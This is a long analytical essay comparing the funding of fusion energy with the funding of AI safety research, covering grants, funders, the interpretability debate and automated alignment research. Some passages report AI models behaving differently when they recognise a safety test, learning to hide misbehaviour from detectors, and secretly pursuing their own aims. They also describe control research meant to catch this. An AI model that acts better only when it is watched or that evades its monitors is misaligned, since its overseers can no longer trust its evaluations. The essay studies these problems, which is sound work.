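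Helion has changed its goals as well as its dates. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Polaris was originally supposed to generate more electricity than it used. Its stated goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy becomes electricity. Helion says the industry had never defined net electricity well. It also removed a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028, and now promises only "initial operations" that year. A milestone contract should prevent such changes, because a funder learns little from an intermediate result if the company can redefine it after missing the target.

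Polaris reached 150 million degrees in February 2026, and Helion says it was the first private machine to achieve measurable deuterium-tritium fusion. The company needs 250 to 300 million degrees for a commercial plant. Two physicists published papers this year that question the design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner argued that, contrary to Helion's assumption, the fuel nuclei in a power plant would probably not stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that it can recover electricity much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool.

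Funding did not fall after either company missed its date. Helion raised $425 million in January 2025, just after the year it had hoped to produce net electricity, and another $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the company added $35 million to that round a week after Neuhauser's article appeared. CFS raised $863 million in the year SPARC was originally supposed to run, and another $1 billion in July 2026. The US government also became more interested. OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa* reports that the Commerce Department signed letters of intent in October for up to $175 million for Helion and $85 million for CFS. The money would pay for research on the semiconductors that control their magnets, and the government would receive a non-voting stake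 in Helion.

The investors may have had good reasons for what looks like a long-horizon preference. A two-year delay reduces the present value of a payoff by about 9% at a discount rate of 5%, and by 36% at 25%, which is closer to the return venture investors expect from a risky young company. Rising demand for electricity could outweigh a loss of that size, and for CFS, so could the successful magnet tests. Helion's investors are harder to judge because the company publishes less about its research than its competitors do. They may have seen encouraging data in private or accepted a bold promise.

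### A few firms with most of the money

CFS has raised $4 billion, or about 30% of all the money that has gone into fusion companies worldwide, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. Helion has raised about $1.5 billion, TAE Technologies more than $1 billion, and Pacific Fusion over $900 million. Together these four have received nearly half of the total, and more than 50 other companies share the rest.

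Investors may have concentrated on these firms because they had the best results. But results also depend on funding, since a company must pay for a full-size magnet before it can test one. An investor who waits for visible results will tend to favour companies that others have already funded, even if a company with less money has a better design. Companies in the 2026 survey named funding as their main short-term challenge, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). A year earlier, the typical company estimated that it needed about $700 million more to build its first plant.

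Even the leading companies may be reaching the limits of venture capital. Mumgaard told Congress that they were at the "absolute edge" of what it could fund, and CFS raised part of its latest round from pension and sovereign wealth funds, which can usually wait longer for returns and may need to. John Holdren, President Obama's former science adviser, supports fusion research but does not expect a commercial plant before the second half of the century. He warns that investors who expect returns much sooner will be disappointed, and that their disappointment could set the field back, as happened to clean energy start-ups after 2011.

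## What AI safety funders have paid for

Private fusion companies can promise investors that they will sell electricity, but most AI safety research has nothing comparable to sell, so it depends on foundations, governments and AI companies. The largest of the foundations has long been Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, which it says reflects its growing number of donors.

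The foundation has published its reasons for many grants, including one for theoretical work that its own advisers doubted.

### How much money there is

In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $4 million. That comes to roughly $80 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people looking for grants, gives much higher estimates for the years since:

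| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Three smaller funders | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

Some of these numbers are guesses. The Longview forecast doubles the growth from the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation forecast depends on how much of a planned $1 billion goes to AI safety. A little money is counted twice because some funders give to others. The SFF figure covers all its grants, although *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts AI's share at about 86%.

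The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a database of the field's events and grants. The fund had paid only $18.7 million to named AI safety projects when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November.

The largest forecast looks credible, though. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). The foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion this year, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Some of the grants will take two or three years to spend.

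The total also depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. For 2024, the *Genealogy* puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at about $28 million. The foundation's own figure, which uses a broader definition, is about six times as large.

Government grants in the *Genealogy* total about $339 million, nearly half from the UK AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it. Most of this money dates from 2023 to 2025. Spread over three to five years, the total would be about $70 million to $110 million a year. The *Genealogy* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its list of individual grants includes only $177 million from Open Philanthropy over the whole period. The foundation committed about three times that in 2024 and 2025 alone, so the conclusion is probably due to grants missing from the list.

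AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is the hardest part to estimate. In 2023, the teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, may have cost about $32 million (plausible range: $19 million to $54 million). That estimate multiplies guesses about team size by typical salaries, then doubles the result to cover other costs, so it probably leaves out much of the cost of computing. The companies have grown much larger since then, and their safety spending has probably grown too. Their promises are a poor guide to that spending. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team the following May.

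The best estimate of AI safety spending, excluding the companies' own teams, is a little over $600 million for 2025 and, if funders carry out their plans, close to $1.9 billion for 2026. The estimate also excludes most ordinary university research and work on problems such as privacy and bias. Spending has clearly risen many times over since 2023, though part of the estimated increase comes from counting more funders and more kinds of work.

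### Reviewing research that few people could judge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 under another name and turned to technical research in 2013. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, studied the mathematics of idealised reasoners, including how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. MIRI hoped this work would eventually help people build advanced AI that behaved reliably, but nobody could test it on such a system because none existed.

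In 2016 Open Philanthropy assessed the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five of its best recent papers and results. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, divided four of the papers among themselves to review. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed those papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss their findings.

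Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, but one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written the paper he or she reviewed. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial, and agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

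MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the foundation could not learn much from the review. For example, if reviewers were unimpressed by 80% of good research of this kind and 90% of bad research, a funder that started with even odds would still give the research a 47% chance of being good after a lukewarm review, and a 67% chance after an enthusiastic one.

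The foundation considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year. Its staff thought they could make a case for any amount from zero to the full $1.5 million, and chose one they felt would accurately signal their attitude.

Most of the foundation's reasons for giving MIRI anything had little to do with the papers. It was unsure of its own verdict, partly because few people were qualified to judge the work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, was among the most optimistic about MIRI. The foundation wanted more people and more varied approaches in a small field, and credited MIRI with explaining early on why it might be hard to give an AI the right goals. It also counted part of the grant as payment for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

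MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far. Bigger ones soon followed:

| Award | Amount | Period | Main reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Possible value despite strong doubts |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive outside review |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | Retraining programmers for safety work |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Amount set by a committee |
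| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Amount set by a committee |

The increase in 2017 came sooner than the foundation had expected. Open Philanthropy explains in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning those probabilities. This was the one result that outside academics had not reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

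After the review, the foundation was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it had a stronger argument that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement.

One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence if a funder keeps looking until it finds one. This was somewhat less of a concern for the foundation, because it had previously looked for someone equally qualified and enthusiastic and found nobody.

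The later grants are harder to explain. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the same basic pros and cons as before and says that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant. The small 2018 grant paid for stipends and guidance for people changing careers, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018). By 2020 the foundation was providing $4.38 million a year, about 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for that year and the next.

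The five grants total about $14.8 million. They are strong evidence that AI safety funders sometimes support theory without clear intermediate results. But the first large increase followed an intermediate result. The foundation had also warned MIRI in 2016 that support after two years would probably require a stronger case that was easier to evaluate, or new achievements elsewhere. That condition could have pushed MIRI towards work that was easier for outsiders to judge.

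MIRI had other patient donors. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave it $15.6 million, more than all five Open Philanthropy grants combined. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $4 million the same year. The *Genealogy* reports that MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Advanced AI has so far come from deep learning, as the 2016 advisers feared, but that doesn't prove MIRI's research was worthless.

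### A policy of accepting failure

Months before its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based giving". It was willing to support work that had more than a 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. For example, it would value a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It suspected that a few enormous successes, including early research on the contraceptive pill, accounted for much of the good philanthropy had done.

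The policy addresses the first premise of the early-results argument, that funders must justify their spending. The foundation argued that philanthropists can support unproven ideas and decades-long work because they have less need to make a profit or convince a wide audience. But it admitted that its staff might avoid a good grant because they would struggle to defend it in a public write-up. To reduce this pressure, staff first made their case internally, and others wrote the public explanation after decision-makers approved the basic idea.

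The first MIRI grant followed this policy only partly. The foundation funded research that most of its experts doubted, but it gave a third of the yearly amount it had considered, partly because of what a larger grant would signal. A funder interested only in expected value might also have started small, because a one-year grant let it wait for better evidence and because a larger endorsement could persuade other donors to give more than they should.

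The foundation's willingness to accept failure did not lead it to favour theory. In March 2017 it gave $30 million in general support to OpenAI, then a non-profit, which was already training and testing machine-learning systems. The grant was eight times the size of the one it gave MIRI later that year. Critics have since called the OpenAI grant a serious mistake. A hits-based funder should expect mistakes, so it is hard to tell from a few failures whether it is choosing badly.

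In 2026, Coefficient Giving made an initial grant of $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. MIRI received $500,000 in 2016 after a review involving 12 technical experts. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and a strong reputation can reassure a funder before a project has any results.

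### Five programmes

Other AI safety programmes range from quick experiments to attempts at mathematical guarantees:

| Programme | Sum | Horizon | Main work | What further money depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call | About $40 million | Varies by grant | Experiments on language models, some theory | A new decision by staff |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | About £27 million | Fixed-term projects | Theory and experiments | Varies by project |
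| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years | Mathematical guarantees for AI systems | Reviews by the programme's leaders |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Historically about $6 million a year | Usually short | Individuals and new projects | A new application |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30–40 million a year | Regular rounds | Research and policy organisations | A new application |

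Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million over five months and was ready to spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. It offered grants ranging from money for access to AI models to much larger sums, and applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* lists 21 research areas, many of which involve experiments on language models, such as testing whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals. The call was also open to theory, including research on what kinds of behaviour training tends to produce.

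The Alignment Project covers similar experiments but also invites work in fields such as complexity theory and game theory. Its backers include governments, charities and AI companies.

Safeguarded AI is the closest of the five to a transformative project. Its funder, ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research modelled partly on DARPA, wants to combine a mathematical model of some part of the world with a precise definition of safety. An AI system would have to prove that its plan met the definition, or that the chance of failure was acceptably low. A proof based on a bad model would be worth little, so much of the project's value depends on several difficult parts working together.

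ARIA later dropped a planned £18 million award for a new organisation that would have developed the machine-learning part of the programme, and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools. These tools might be useful even if the complete system never works, so the change moved the programme somewhat closer to piecemeal development.

The two private funds choose projects differently. LTFF's part-time grantmakers usually give between $5,000 and $200,000, according to the fuller profiles in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. SFF recruits several temporary evaluators, who each rate how valuable more money would be to each applicant, and a computer program uses their ratings to propose grants. The process deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, much like the golden tickets that Wang tested.

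Several of these funders rely more on renewing grants than on milestones agreed at the start. This is still staged funding, and the funders can continue after a disappointing result. But a researcher who doesn't know what will secure the next grant may avoid projects that might fail, like the worker in Manso's model who fears dismissal.

### Experiments or theory?

The grants in the *Genealogy*, about $764 million in all, allow a rough comparison. The rule here is to count a grant as experimental if it mainly pays for testing or improving existing kinds of model. A grant counts as theoretical or long-horizon if it mainly pays for mathematics or methods aimed at future systems. Open Philanthropy's own pages supply the MIRI figure:

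| Kind of work | Grants counted | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Evaluations 96.7; Redwood Research 32; robustness 30; interpretability 1 | 160 | 21% |
| Theoretical or long-horizon | Safeguarded AI 74; Center for Human-Compatible AI 16.6; MIRI 14.6 | 105 | 14% |
| Neither, mixed or unclear | Mainly fieldbuilding, governance and general support | 499 | 65% |

Redwood Research tests ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade safeguards. Robustness research aims to help models handle attacks and unfamiliar situations, and interpretability research studies what happens inside them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how machines could learn what people want. The center also runs experiments, so counting all its funding as theoretical overstates the amount spent on theory.

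The gap between experiments and theory is too small to trust. About $76 million of the experimental total consists of the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. The *Genealogy* lists these budgets under evaluations, but the bodies also do other work. Without these budgets, the experimental total would be about $84 million, less than the total for theory.

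The list is also incomplete. It includes only about $1 million for interpretability, yet Open Philanthropy made a single interpretability grant of $2.6 million to the research group EleutherAI in 2023. The grant totals leave out research that AI companies paid for themselves, which includes much of the field's best-known work. Counting it would probably raise the share of funding that goes to experiments, since the companies have current models to test and products to protect.

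Companies show the same preference when they fund outsiders. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum set up, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects in a recent round. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes calls for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One project is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. These are practical problems, and researchers can test many of the solutions on existing systems.

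Investors favor step-by-step research even more strongly. The *Genealogy* lists about $268 million of venture capital for AI safety start-ups, more than 80% of which went to four companies in AI security. Businesses already want to protect their models from attack, so these companies can sell early versions of their products, as solar manufacturers could. Mathematicians working on the safety of future systems have no such customers.

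By contrast, the largest recent philanthropic grants include $160 million that Coefficient Giving gave this year to Resolution, a new organisation for "rigorous alignment research", which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

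If all of Resolution's work counts as theoretical, theory receives $170 million, or 55%, of the total for these three grants and Tsimerman's initial one. If Resolution spends half its money on experiments, the share falls to 29%. The foundation picked these examples to show its growing ambition, and they make up less than a third of what it expects to commit this year, so neither percentage describes its grants as a whole. But a funder that insisted on quick, measurable results would probably not give its largest grant to an organisation that leans towards theory.

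### Too little money, or too few people to spend it?

Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time is now the main thing stopping it from doing more. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, made this argument in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if the foundation hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

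A reader who had worked as a temporary evaluator for SFF was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He argued that SFF's evaluators could investigate such organisations in a month or two, so either these investigations were easy and Coefficient Giving should do them too, or SFF was doing harm by giving money away so quickly.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation could be short of money for several reasons. It might want other donors, since relying on one funder is risky. Its plans might be useful but less valuable than other work the foundation could fund. It might have found a new use for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its request. He added that private information made him doubt some of SFF's choices.

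Both could be right. SFF mostly responds to applications. Muehlhauser's team increasingly decides what kind of organisation is missing and then recruits someone to start it, which takes more time. He said his team had not received good applications for many of the gaps it wanted to fill. A larger budget alone would not solve that shortage of suitable projects.

With this shift, people whose ideas don't match Coefficient Giving's plans may also find it harder to have them considered, even as the foundation's budget grows. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed in January 2026, and the foundation reassigned staff from it to look for important gaps. It has since warned that it will keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets.

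Some job seekers find the hiring process discouraging. Readers of Muehlhauser's post complained that organisations beg for staff, attract thousands of applications and then reject almost everyone. One, who wanted to make grants for research on increasing human intelligence, had asked people at Coefficient Giving whether it was worth applying for a job and received no answer. In response to the general complaint, Muehlhauser said his team had hired several people straight from university, but could take on only so many before it needed more managers. These complaints are about hiring, so they are weak evidence of how the foundation judges research proposals.

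Individual researchers have a more direct reason to worry about money. LTFF has been one of the main places for them to apply. It accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. In April 2026 it said it was in a transitional period and hiring new leaders, and the *Bulletin* warns that its payments may be delayed. The fund's typical grant has been about $25,000, compared with more than $250,000 at Open Philanthropy. A theorist could therefore struggle to get a year's salary while a new institute gets $10 million in less than two weeks.

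New funding sources may fill part of this gap. Lightcone Commons, which uses SFF's evaluation process, planned to give about $20 million in its first round, with decisions due in late October. But a funder with few staff will still find one large grant easier to manage than hundreds of small ones, which favours organisations over individuals in both experimental and theoretical work.

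## Does the fusion comparison carry over to AI safety?

Fusion and AI safety research both need funders to pay for work whose main benefit may be decades away. But fusion researchers can measure how close they are to a working power plant, and they expect to have customers if they build one. A late plant would still be useful, while safety research may be worth little if it arrives after the system it was meant to make safe.

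### Measuring progress

Physicists know roughly what fusion gain a power plant needs, but AI safety researchers have no comparable target. They can count how often a model lies in a test, but nobody has a formula for converting that count into the probability that a much more capable model will cause a disaster.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that measuring an advanced system's safety directly would require giving it the chance to do serious harm, which is too dangerous. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply. The paper calls judging them a "fuzzy" task because it has no clear standard of success and experts can reasonably disagree. Improvements in a model's abilities are usually easier to measure, since developers can train it, run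 a benchmark and adjust. A funder who insists on measurable progress will therefore find more of it in capabilities research than in safety research.

A proxy can also improve while the danger stays the same. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The intervention itself might have caused some of that misbehaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt it. Plasma physicists have measurement problems too, but they don't have to account for a plasma recognising a test and changing its behaviour.

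Running more tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 0.03% chance of passing them all. If it passes by recognising that it is being tested, and this works either on all five tests or on none, the chance is still 20%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers will combine many such results and become far too confident.

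In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. The Princeton tokamak fell short of breaking even, and physicists could use the result to plan the next machine. An overconfident AI safety assessment, however, could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

### Who would pay for safety?

AI companies already pay for some safety research because their customers want it. A business won't buy an assistant that reveals private data or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Companies have less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Suppose a $10 million project would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand. The project is worth $100 million to society. But a company that could lose at most $50 billion, its entire value, would gain only $5 million, so it should turn the project down.

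A law could create a buyer by making AI companies prove that their systems are safe, as drug companies must do before they can sell a drug. But the AI companies would then want the cheapest evidence that regulators accept. If the tests were poor, companies would spend money on passing them, as drug companies do when they rely on a bad surrogate endpoint.

A buyer also checks whether the product works. A power company will notice if a fusion plant produces no electricity. A foundation that pays for safety research may never find out whether the research helped, because there could be many reasons a disaster did not happen.

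### How long funders can wait

Nanda and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they particularly value work that would pay off by then. At the slow end of forecasts, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100.

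Delaying a fusion plant by ten years reduces its present value by about 39% at a 5% discount rate. Safety research that misses its deadline could lose nearly all its value. Take two invented projects that cost the same:

| | Quick project | Long project |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 3 years | 15 years |
| Chance of success | 50% | 20% |
| Value of a success that is still useful | 10 | 50 |
| Expected value if powerful AI arrives in 5 years | 5 | 0 |
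| Expected value if it arrives in 25 years | 2.5 | 10 |

The quick project loses half its value over the longer period because AI systems may have changed too much for its methods to work. A funder who is unsure which date is right should choose the quick project if the chance of the early date is above 60%, and the long project if it is below 60%. So two funders who are equally patient and care equally about safety could reasonably make opposite choices because they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive.

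The example leaves out ways to improve either option. With 25 years available, a funder could pay for a series of quick projects that build on one another. Nanda and colleagues expect most long-term progress to come this way, and would want frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away. The long project would look much better if AI systems could do enough of the work to finish it within five years.

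### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, disagree about how much of their work should aim at quick, measurable results. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue the field's most ambitious goal, reverse-engineering a neural network completely, but announced in December 2025 that it had changed course. The team now checks its work against "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that should track progress towards a real safety goal. In one task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues can discover it.

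The strongest reason Nanda and colleagues give is that they found it easy to fool themselves without such tests. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They got better at reconstructing the activity from these parts, but could not tell how useful the improvement was. The method's results on practical tasks were often disappointing, although it was good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. It also did no better than a much simpler method at stopping Sonnet 4.5 from recognising when it was being tested. The team now tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and to drop it if it isn't.

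Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. If they don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. He compares using a method without that knowledge to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

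Gao also thinks ambitious research has good intermediate results. Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by removing everything the explanation leaves out and checking whether the model still performs as well. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they had trained these models to be easy to understand, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests. A funder could see from these results that the field is advancing, but not how far it still has to go.

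Unlike Goertzel and Wigmore, both sides in this dispute want intermediate results, but they disagree about which ones count as progress. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to show that ambitious work helps with practical tasks. Gao also wants to measure how completely researchers can explain a model, even before the explanation is useful.

One reader of Gao's post replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a person cannot keep track of all the detail in a model, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The reader asked how Gao's goal differs from the pragmatic one if he would settle for less. Another reader defended Gao by arguing that practical tools are limited, because if developers use a tool to detect bad behaviour and then train the model not to trigger it, the model may learn to hide the behaviour.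 Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions.

Time pressure is another reason the team changed course. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda sees no way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. A critique of Nanda's approach, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, likewise calls pure interpretability a "slow burn bet" that is hard to sell when people expect powerful AI soon.

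Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that people rarely know in advance how an important discovery will be useful. Newton could not have predicted what his mechanics would lead to, and might never have developed it if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Rohin Shah, whom Nanda and colleagues thank for shaping their views, replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

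Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they want part of the field to continue it. But they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. If so, researchers already prefer long-horizon work, and funders who ask for early results might be correcting for that preference. The team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering gets too much attention.

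The dispute is only weak evidence about funders. Nanda and colleagues say that Google gives them a lot of freedom and that they did not change course to prove their usefulness to the company.

### Do grantmakers rely on superficial markers?

Some people in AI safety complain that grantmakers rarely examine a proposal's technical details and rely mostly on superficial markers, perhaps including a researcher's reputation or connections. One reply is that the field's private funders understand the problem better than most politicians would, because they took an interest before it was fashionable. But understanding why AI might be dangerous does not qualify someone to judge a mathematical proposal.

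Coefficient Giving does not always work this way. It examined MIRI's research in detail before making its first grant to MIRI, though it approved Jacob Tsimerman's institute so quickly that his reputation probably influenced the decision heavily.

Reputation may be a reasonable guide when better evidence doesn't exist. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, but a funder can't tell from that whether the proof is relevant to real AI systems. A funder who relies on reputation will still tend to miss good work by unknown researchers.

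Much more money might also make the problem worse. If most researchers in a field do weak work, they may start to reward it and teach newcomers to copy it. Machine learning is a possible counterexample, because it grew very large, partly with public money, and kept improving. But machine learning researchers can usually test whether a new method works, so the field's history is less reassuring about theoretical safety research than about experimental work.

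### Automated safety research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do measurable safety research. They chose ten failures with public tests, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, and used the resulting scores to improve their proposals. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

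Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each failure, they also hid one safety test from the agents.

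The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvements also appeared on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

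The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200. The total costs are therefore much closer than the hourly rates suggest, but the agents produce many methods that they have already tested.

This might make measurable safety work so cheap that funders should spend more of their money on work that nobody can yet measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that if agents take over well-specified problems, researchers can spend more time on "vaguer, riskier bets".

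Whether the fusion comparison carries over depends on the cheap methods working outside the experiment. Wen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers had closed 23% in a week. But when the team tried one of the best methods on a production model, it made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues had more success with a Claude Sonnet 5 agent, which trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent had been trying to improve the model's score on the same kind of audit used to measure the gap, so the result shows little about failures the audit misses.

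Some failures may also appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Agents would need much longer experiments to study these, which would make even measurable research slow and expensive. The original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a broader claim than the new one, which covers only failures that researchers already understand well.

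Agents may also become good at work that is hard to measure. In the August study, agents that started from researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. The field could then have plenty of theoretical research but too few people who can tell whether it is right.

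Cheap automated research could be a reason to spend more on measurement. With each good new test, the agents would have another failure to fix, just as drug companies could use the surrogates from the Framingham study. Wen and colleagues expect designing tests to become the main bottleneck. Finally, scarce work isn't necessarily valuable, so a funder would still need some reason to think a particular theory might help.

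Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models that did the research. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported earlier, in *A3*, that an agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. They too worked at Anthropic or through its fellowship programme. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check the results.

### Fusion and the race to build AI

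Two writers who know fusion well have compared it mostly with building AI rather than with making AI safe. Heninger, who worked on fusion before turning to AI policy, argues that the two industries have similar incentives but very different cultures. Fusion companies with academic roots tend to cooperate. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems supplies its superconducting tape to other fusion companies. AI companies, by contrast, talk openly about beating their rivals. Heninger thinks the culture is largely a choice, so AI companies could cooperate too.

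One reader replied that the incentives are different because an AI company that gets ahead might use its systems to build better ones until nobody could catch up, while a second fusion company could still sell electricity. Heninger answered that nobody knows whether AI will improve itself that quickly.

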